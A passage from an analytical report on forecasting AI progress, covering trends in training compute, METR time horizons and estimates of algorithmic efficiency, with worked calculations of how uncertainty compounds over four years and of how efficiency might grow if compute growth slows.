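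### The 2018 slowdown in training compute

The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but training compute probably hasn't had one. Epoch AI studied models that were among the ten largest when they were released. A single line fitted to all of them from 2010 to May 2024 gives growth of 5.3-fold a year, but a line that bends around 2018 fits much better. When Epoch AI resampled the data 1,000 times, the bent line fit better every time. It gives growth of 4.2-fold a year since the bend.

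The 80% interval for the date of the bend runs from October 2016 to August 2019, almost three years. The estimated growth rate since then depends on how one fits the trend line and whether one includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These two systems for playing the board game Go used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games.

| Line fitted to the ten largest models | AlphaGo systems | Latest yearly growth | Growth over four years |
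|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | Excluded | 5.30 | 790 |
| Bend | Excluded | 4.17 | 300 |
| Bend | Included | 3.33 | 120 |
| Bend and sudden jump | Excluded | 4.82 | 540 |
| Bend and sudden jump | Included | 4.35 | 360 |

The highest four-year forecast is more than six times the lowest, although all five rows use nearly the same data. None of this spread comes from future shocks, so the error formula doesn't include it.

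Knowing why growth slowed would help forecasters choose between the lines. Epoch AI suggests that early AI experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large, specially built clusters. If so, the growth before 2018 was a one-time catch-up and forecasters should leave it out. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but language models followed a similar pattern. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth for the ten largest slowed to about 5-fold a year around 2020, when they caught up with the largest models of any kind.

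Leaving out the early years shortens the record, which widens the band. With noise of 0.3, the full 14-year record gives a central forecast of 790-fold growth over four years and a 95% band of 180 to 3,400. The six years after the bend give a central forecast of about 310 and a band of 42 to 2,300. An analyst who can't tell which record to use could report a range that covers both bands, 42 to 3,400. That seems more honest than choosing one line and reporting only its band.

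Letting the data choose where the trend bends can also make the estimated growth rate very uncertain. When Epoch AI allowed a bend in the trend for all notable models, the interval for the latest growth rate ran from 3.9-fold to over 100,000-fold a year, because in some resamples the bend came so late that few models were left after it. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) note in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that with short records, fitting more than one parameter often makes forecasts worse. A straight line may therefore forecast better than a more realistic curve, even when the analyst is fairly sure that the trend isn't straight.

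### How the starting year changes the time-horizon trend

METR's time-horizon record, which is half as long, shows the same problem. METR calculated the doubling time from three starting years and with two sets of tasks, the original 170 and the revised 228.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
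| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. If the trend since 2019 continued for two years from then, the horizon would reach about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks. The trend since 2023 would give about 260 hours, and the trend since 2024 about 1,600 hours, most of a working year. With noise of 0.3, the error formula gives a 95% band of 22 to 230 hours around the 70-hour forecast, and both of the other forecasts lie above that band.

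So far, adding models has changed the trend less than moving the starting year has. Poleg's chart of METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026 shows doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated the trend one year at a time and put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

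In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra had raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had become steeper. The OECD's scenarios use only one rate. If progress on software tasks continues, the horizon doubles every seven months and grows 116-fold in four years. If it doubled every 131 days, it would grow 2,300-fold. The "progress continues" class therefore describes a very different 2030 depending on when one thinks the current trend began.

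Some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

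The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, so it includes this easy stretch. But horizons also grew quickly beyond that stretch. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every four months. The easy stretch probably exaggerates the steeper trends somewhat but does not fully account for them.

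### What the formula leaves out

A break in the trend after the forecast is made can cause more error than any single shock, because its effect grows every year. If training runs stopped getting longer, compute might grow 3.4-fold a year instead of about 5-fold. Over four years, it would grow 134-fold instead of 625-fold, which is below the 95% band even for a 20-year record with noise of 0.3. Forecasters know this break could happen, but the formula can't include it because it hasn't yet appeared in the data.

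A break in the other direction may already have begun. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with access to internal data examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports their central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, the new rate has only about one year of data behind it, which is too little for the formula, because estimating the noise requires at least two yearly changes.

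Forecasting from causes instead of dates could help with breaks in a trend that analysts can see coming. Lafond and colleagues tested whether cumulative production predicts the cost of 51 products better than time does. The two did about equally well, mainly because production had also grown exponentially, but only a forecast based on production can show what happens if production slows. Compute and time horizons have likewise grown together since 2019. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model linking them to estimate that slower compute growth could delay month-long horizons at 80% reliability by seven years. However, a record in which everything grew together provides little evidence about which growth caused which.

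Extrapolating a short record can't locate a ceiling. Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped curve, whose early part looks exponential. METR doesn't fit such a curve to time horizons because the growth hasn't slowed, and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. When a trend is extrapolated far enough to reach a ceiling, the upper limit therefore has to come from estimates of power, chips and money.

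A list that includes only models larger than any before them can never go down, so a poor year appears as a gap and the data look less noisy than they are. When the values are estimates, the list also tends to favour models whose values are too high. The measured growth rate also depends on how "largest" is defined. Epoch AI once counted models that stood out from others released within two years of them, and later switched to models that were among the ten largest when released. Applied to the same data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year and the new one 5.3-fold, which compound over four years to 190-fold and 790-fold.

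Epoch AI also checked what a forecaster would have found using only models released before GPT-3 in mid-2020. Training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8) and 6.9-fold for the ten largest (5.9 to 8.0). The growth that followed, about 4-fold to 5-fold a year, fell in the gap between the two intervals, so a forecaster would have missed it by relying on either interval alone but captured it by using both groups to set the limits.

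The formula also treats every data point as exact, but many are estimates. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency are even noisier. Nguyen and Fithian report that an expert estimated the human time for 29% of METR's tasks because there were no valid measurements. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time wouldn't change if this affected all models equally, but it would if the bias grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for that.

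Measurement errors are largest for the newest models, which most affect the trend's end point. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks and few were long enough to show its limits. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had also not published horizons for some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

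Measuring stronger systems requires harder tasks, and changing the tasks can change the trend. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the AI systems were the same. METR considers the new set better but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

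METR changed the measure again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. Ideally, METR would test every old model on the new tasks so that the whole record used one measure, but for the January revision it could do this for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The trend since 2019 still depends on the original tasks for its first three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

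## How fast algorithmic efficiency has improved

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), collects estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Including their error ranges, the estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Almost all of them come from one of two methods.

### Lines through the cheapest models

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of capability and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this method to image classification in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. AlexNet, a 2012 network, had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until they matched that accuracy, and counted the operations each one needed.

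| Network | Year | Saving in training compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44× |

The yearly gain between two models is:

yearly gain = (compute of earlier model ÷ compute of later model)^(1 ÷ years between them)

From AlexNet to EfficientNet, the total saving was 44-fold over seven years, which is a yearly gain of 44^(1/7) = 1.7. A line through all six points has about the same slope. The yearly figure is fairly robust because it covers seven years. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the images instead of 90, its accuracy would have been almost the same. The total saving would then have been only 30-fold, but the yearly gain would still have been 1.6.

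Errors matter far more over short periods. A factor-of-two error in an estimate of training compute changes the calculated yearly gain by 10% over seven years, by a factor of 4 over six months and by a factor of 4,096 over one month. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, the formula turns this into a yearly gain of 5^12, or 244 million times. Most of the difference probably came from the two companies' methods rather than from progress during that month.

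The same problem affects one of the highest published estimates, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It was written by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks (standard tests), then fitted a separate line for each of 12 score thresholds, six of which are shown here.

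| Score threshold | Period | Models on the line | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 7 | 16× |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 40 | January to September 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 2.1× |

The median of the 12 slopes is 16-fold a year. The figure of 60 is a weighted average on a logarithmic scale (57 before rounding), and it depends heavily on the 45-point threshold, whose line covers less than seven months. Without that line, the average falls to 25. Scher left Grok 4 out of the main analysis because its compute estimate was too uncertain. With Grok 4 included, the slope at 50 points exceeds 10^16-fold a year.

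The 20-point line is probably the most reliable, because it is long and has the most models. GPT-4 scored 21.5 in March 2023, and over the next 28 months the compute needed to reach 20 points fell by a factor of 8.6 a year. The lines for lower thresholds probably start too high. They also begin with GPT-4, which scored far above those thresholds, because the data lack older models that used less compute.

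### Equations linking capability, compute and date

The other method fits an equation to many models at once, including those that never set a record for low compute. *A Rosetta Stone* does this with a scale that joins 38 benchmarks and 179 models. On that scale, the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The equation is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

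Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The study estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained using the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

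This result is very sensitive to k. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20-fold a year. Nobody knows why the Llama 3.1 figure is so different.

With other choices of method, the same dataset gives central estimates from 2.7 to 20 times a year. Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the estimate from 6 times a year to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Estimating k from all the models together gives only 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models one follows. But this method probably attributes too much of the improvement to compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. A simple regression on compute and date gives 20,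 with an interval of 7 to 40.

Earlier studies used similar equations. In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed about 45% of progress in image classification to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives Erdil and Besiroglu's rate as a halving of the required compute every 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months. In the main early study of language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023.

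### The estimates compared

The table converts the main estimates to yearly gains. The ranges are 95% intervals unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Data | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
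| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Language models | 3.6 | 2 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, 2025, most capable models | Language models on a joint scale | 6 | 1 to 50, across Llama generations |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, 2025, most efficient models | Language models on a joint scale | 9 | 3 to 40, across Llama generations |
| Scher, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (average) | 2 to 200 (80%, around a best guess of 20) |
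| Ho, February 2026 | Review of the literature | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%, a judgement) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Four earlier estimates combined | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 (used in simulations) |

The rows are not independent, because Ho led both the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone*, and several estimates use Epoch AI's compute figures. The 2024 study's interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 when Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data.

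Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves can differ widely depending on which studies an author cites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2- to 6-fold per year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold.

Tadepalli's estimate is the newest but not necessarily the best guide to training, because it is meant to measure how much cheaper models become to run. Half its weight goes to an estimate based on the prices of open models from April 2024 to November 2025, which imply a gain of 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half goes to three studies of training that mostly cover the years before 2024. One of these counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which amount to 9% a year. If its weight were divided between the other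 two, the combined estimate would rise from 2.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year.

Ho's estimate is higher because it is meant to cover all stages of training in recent models. Ho presents it as a personal judgement that could change from day to day.

### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the studies measure different things. Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models due to better methods, at a given level of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress directly would require knowing how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with today's compute, which nobody has tested.

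Matching an existing model's capabilities is usually easier than reaching them first. Followers know that the goal is achievable, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute. The apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer trying to build the most capable model has no better model to distill.

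Effective compute is meant to describe the best models, so it should be calculated from frontier progress. Multiplying training compute by a catch-up rate of 60 would greatly exaggerate how fast those models improve. Catch-up progress matters more for how quickly a capability spreads. If a developer first reaches a dangerous capability with 10^26 FLOP, others could match it a year later with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the catch-up rate is 3, or with less than 2 × 10^24 if it is 60. A government that restricts only training runs above a certain size would have to lower its limit much sooner at the higher rate.

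People who disagree about Scher's method may disagree less about how fast catch-up is. One critic called the method unreliable but, when challenged to make a forecast, predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall 13-fold in the year to September 2026, compared with Scher's prediction of 20-fold. Results from Alibaba's Qwen models also suggest that catch-up can be fast. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a fall of at least 46-fold a year. However, the newer model wrote about seven times as much text on the tests, so some of its advantage came from reasoning for longer.

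### What else the estimates mix together

Algorithms alone seem unlikely to explain the higher estimates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make it nearly a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that the two models' algorithms differ enough to account for this, and suspects that better training data played a large part. Developers now filter their data carefully, buy material from experts and generate more with other models. Gains from better data still count as algorithmic efficiency here, but they may not continue at the same rate as gains from better algorithms.

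*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues for low estimates. It says that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer design that modern language models use, have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 at a six-hundredth of the training cost seven years later. It attributes roughly 6-fold of the reduction to cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold to better use of the hardware, 5-fold to algorithms and 8-fold to data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so training compute fell about 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. This happens to equal the rate for AlexNet, and both rates are for capabilities that were modest by 2025 standards.

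Multiplying compute growth by efficiency growth also risks double counting. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. Some of that gain may come from engineering that keeps larger groups of chips running at full speed. An analyst who has already counted all the operations those chips perform would count that part twice by multiplying by the full 4-fold gain. Some measured gains may also come from growing compute, because a few older innovations save more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how analysts could mistake these gains for a steady flow of new ideas.

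**Post-training.** Developers first train language models to predict text (pretraining), then refine them in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct reasoning. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, so it missed improvements such as those in early reasoning models, which Ho puts at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Later studies include some of these improvements in their capability scores but usually leave out the compute spent on post-training. If a model used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, its total compute would be twice the recorded figure, and its compute saving would look twice as large as it was. Scher believes that post-training added less than 10% to the compute for most of the models studied, though much more for Grok 4. Developers publish too little for anyone to calculate a trend.

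A single benchmark rarely allows comparisons over more than a year or two, because old models score zero on hard tests and new ones score nearly full marks on easy tests. Combining benchmarks makes the record longer, but developers may train their models to do well on the best-known tests. *A Rosetta Stone* tested for this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies had reported results for with benchmarks they had not. Models did better on the reported benchmarks by only 0.12 units, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. Such training probably makes the estimates somewhat too high, but it can't explain most of the measured gain.

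The equations also tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Suppose a small developer uses 10 units of compute, and a large one uses 100 units with methods that are twice as efficient. The large developer has 20 times as much effective compute, but an analyst who assumes equal methods sees only a tenfold difference and so overestimates how much compute adds to capability. If both developers then increase their compute 5-fold and their efficiency 3-fold, the analyst will estimate that efficiency grew 1.6-fold instead of 3-fold. If the large developer's methods were half as efficient as the small one's, the analyst would estimate 9.6-fold from the same growth.

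Parker Whitfill raised this objection to the 2024 study, and Ho calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Analysts would need to compare models from a single developer or run experiments that change only the algorithm, because more data of the same kind would not remove the error.

### Four years at 2 to 50 times a year

Ho's range compounds very quickly. The table also shows effective compute if training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year.

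| Yearly efficiency gain | Efficiency after four years | Effective compute after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16× | 10,000× |
| 10 | 10,000× | 6.3 million× |
| 50 | 6.3 million× | 3.9 billion× |

The highest and lowest values for efficiency differ by a factor of about 390,000. The widest range for training compute from extrapolating its record, 42-fold to 3,400-fold over four years, spans a factor of about 80. Efficiency therefore contributes far more uncertainty to effective compute than training compute does.

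The table assumes that the rate is constant but unknown. If the rate varied from year to year, with each year's value drawn independently from Ho's range, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, and the 80% range after four years would narrow to about 400-fold to 250,000-fold. But most of the uncertainty is about what the rate has been, so the table's wider range is safer to use.

Capability growth offers a way to test the ends of the range. On the joint scale, the efficiency gain has to satisfy:

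efficiency gain = e^(yearly capability growth ÷ k) ÷ yearly growth in training compute

If capability grows 0.55 units a year and training compute grows 5-fold, the Llama values of k, 0.12 to 0.20, give efficiency gains of about 3- to 20-fold a year. A 50-fold gain would require a k of 0.10 and a 2-fold gain a k of 0.24, both outside the Llama range. Capability growth is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Combining its low end with the highest k gives a 1.9-fold gain, and combining its high end with the lowest k gives 53-fold, which almost exactly matches Ho's range. For the best models up to 2025, annual gains near 2-fold or 50-fold are possible, but only if capability growth and k are both near opposite ends of their ranges. A range of 3- to 20-fold, which compounds to between 81-fold and 160,000-fold over four years, has better support, though it relies on only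 12 models from one company.

The evidence is strongest against rates below about 1.5 for overall efficiency. Every central estimate that includes all sources of improvement is at least 1.7, the rate implied by the comparisons with AlexNet and GPT-2. The estimate of 9% a year is much lower because it leaves out gains that depend on scale.

Rates of 60-fold or more a year are also hard to believe over several years, even for catching up. After four years at 60-fold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 with about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly what one H100 can perform in a day. The compute needed to match GPT-4, the capability level with the best record, fell much more slowly. The estimates in the thousands or millions all come from lines that cover a few months, and forecasters can ignore them.

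The upper limit is less certain for 2026 and later, because these estimates rely on models released by the end of 2025. If capability growth doubled to 1.1 units a year, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, while k and the growth of training compute stayed the same, efficiency would have to improve about 140-fold a year. The true figure could be much lower, because faster growth in Anthropic's compute could explain part of the acceleration, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company. Still, 50-fold a year may be too low an upper bound for the next few years.

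## Whether algorithmic efficiency can grow when compute does not

All the estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves come from years in which compute was also growing quickly. If power, chips or money slow the growth of compute, efficiency might keep improving at its old rate, slow down too, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. Anyone building a set of scenarios has to decide which of these outcomes to include. In the 27-combination example, the experts excluded slow growth in compute combined with fast gains in efficiency.

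Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. Compute growth then falls to 2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale this halves the growth rate, because 2 is the square root of 4. If efficiency growth halves in the same way, it falls from 3-fold to √3, or about 1.7-fold. After four years:

effective compute if efficiency is independent = (2 × 3)^4 = 1,296

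effective compute if efficiency slows in proportion = (2 × √3)^4 = 144

Without any slowdown, it would have grown about 20,700-fold. The lost compute reduces that growth by a factor of 16, and the dependence of efficiency on compute reduces it by a further factor of 9.

Compute could affect efficiency through the size of training runs, since some methods save more in larger runs, and through research, since people test new methods by training models. A company that stopped building larger models but kept running more experiments would lose the gains from size but could still discover new methods.

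### Methods that save more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the methods behind the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023. They began with a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate reductions.

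These savings were far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the same years. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether the savings grow with scale. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and early-style Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve for each design to runs of 10^16 to roughly 10^17 FLOP:

prediction error − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−α)

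The 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so the Transformer's removable error, the part above 1.9, falls faster as compute grows. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a removable error of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. This ratio more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. Early-style Transformers had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, which suggests that later refinements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale.

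The researchers also calculated the effect of dividing compute better between model size and data. A 2020 study had advised developers to increase model size much faster than data, but a 2022 study found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Switching to the 2022 advice makes little difference in small training runs, but the difference grows with the size of the run.

When the gains are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, the switch to Transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold, the better division of compute 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period could be as low as 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

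The extrapolation covers a factor of about 100,000 in compute, so small errors in the exponents matter. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. The statistical errors in the exponents are much smaller than 25% of the gap. Tuning is a greater worry, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The evidence that the largest gains depend on scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large those gains are.

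If savings grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older design is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, need half the compute of ordinary Transformers at every scale. A series of increasingly large models of this kind gets about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs but shows no yearly improvement relative to ordinary Transformers. The 63% yearly gain would disappear if compute stopped growing, because it comes from the models getting larger.

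But a discovery can also bring a large gain at a fixed scale. At the compute levels of 2017, a modern Transformer would have needed about 77 times less compute than an LSTM. That part of the gain did not require larger computers. Efficiency could keep growing on a fixed stock of chips if researchers kept making discoveries of that size, but the record from 2012 to 2023 contains only one.

Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 (1.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold) if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025. Most of that slower growth would still have come from the Transformer. Forethought also cites two studies in which the saving from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If these studies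 are right, even less of the past progress was independent of scale.

The experiments don't cover the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Developers have almost nothing to reward when a model rarely succeeds, and small models seem to stop improving early. The gains from this training therefore probably depend on scale too, although nobody has measured this directly.

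Forethought points out that scale dependence also weakens any forecast based on past progress at small scales. If new methods become useful, or noticeable, only in larger runs, then researchers with a fixed budget of 10^27 FLOP per run may have more left to discover than researchers limited to 10^18 FLOP did. If compute stalled at its present level, efficiency may therefore improve faster than the slow progress at small scales suggests.

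### Time horizons in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues model the other link, from research compute to new methods. They start by assuming that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute:

time horizon = some function of (efficiency × training compute)

Next they use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, with compute for experiments as the only input to research:

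growth rate of efficiency ∝ efficiency^(−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

Here λ describes how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Efficiency can grow at a constant rate only if the two effects cancel, so that experimental compute to the power λ rises exactly as fast as efficiency to the power β. This gives:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

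Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, and that companies divide their compute between training and experiments in constant shares. Both kinds of compute then grow at the same rate, and:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at fairly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model γ must have been constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

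Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's size matched its training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold. This supports the first equation but doesn't test the second, which is the one in dispute, because models within each family use the same methods.

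They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI system with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability is then projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that milestone comes later, so more of the growth towards it happens after the slowdown. Delays also lengthen if larger models gain less from each increase in compute, as the Llama and Qwen data tentatively suggest. In that version, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. The projected delays are more useful than the dates, which now look too late because METR's trend from 2023 would reach a month of working time in the second half of 2027.

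Leaving out researchers was a simplification, and the paper includes a version with both labour and compute. Estimates for OpenAI give labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, with λ/β at 0.95. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth rate of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Most of that 45% comes directly from smaller training runs, and the effect on efficiency alone is weaker. In the 4-and-3 example, yearly efficiency growth would fall by a factor of 2^(0.95 × 0.33), or about 1.24, from 3-fold to 2.4-fold.

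The 144-fold result also assumes that efficiency growth slows immediately. In the model, growth slows gradually because ideas have not yet become hard to find relative to the existing research budget. If β is 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given budget can produce, efficiency still rises 17-fold over the four years. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would rise about 5-fold, whereas strict proportionality would allow no growth.

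| Efficiency when compute growth falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year | Efficiency after four years | Effective compute after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 81× | 1,296× |
| Depends on labour and compute, OpenAI weights | 34× | 540× |
| Depends on compute only, gradual adjustment | 17× | 272× |
| Depends on compute only, immediate adjustment | 9× | 144× |

A planner who accepts the dependence but not the immediate adjustment would therefore use a lower limit nearer 270 than 144.

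### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Algorithmic efficiency could grow without more compute if AI systems supplied the research labour. Companies can hire only so many people, but each gain in efficiency may let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find further gains. If this process reinforces itself, it is called a software-only singularity, and the compute-only model assumes it does not happen. Joel Becker, one of Whitfill's co-authors, considers proportional growth a reasonable business-as-usual model only as long as no such process begins, according to AI Engineer's summary of his talk.

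Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research. Let r be the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research labour rises by 1%. If compute is fixed and the amount of AI labour is proportional to efficiency, then:

growth rate of efficiency ∝ efficiency^(β × (r − 1))

When r is above 1, each gain in labour more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, and growth accelerates. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Below 1, efficiency keeps rising but ever more slowly.

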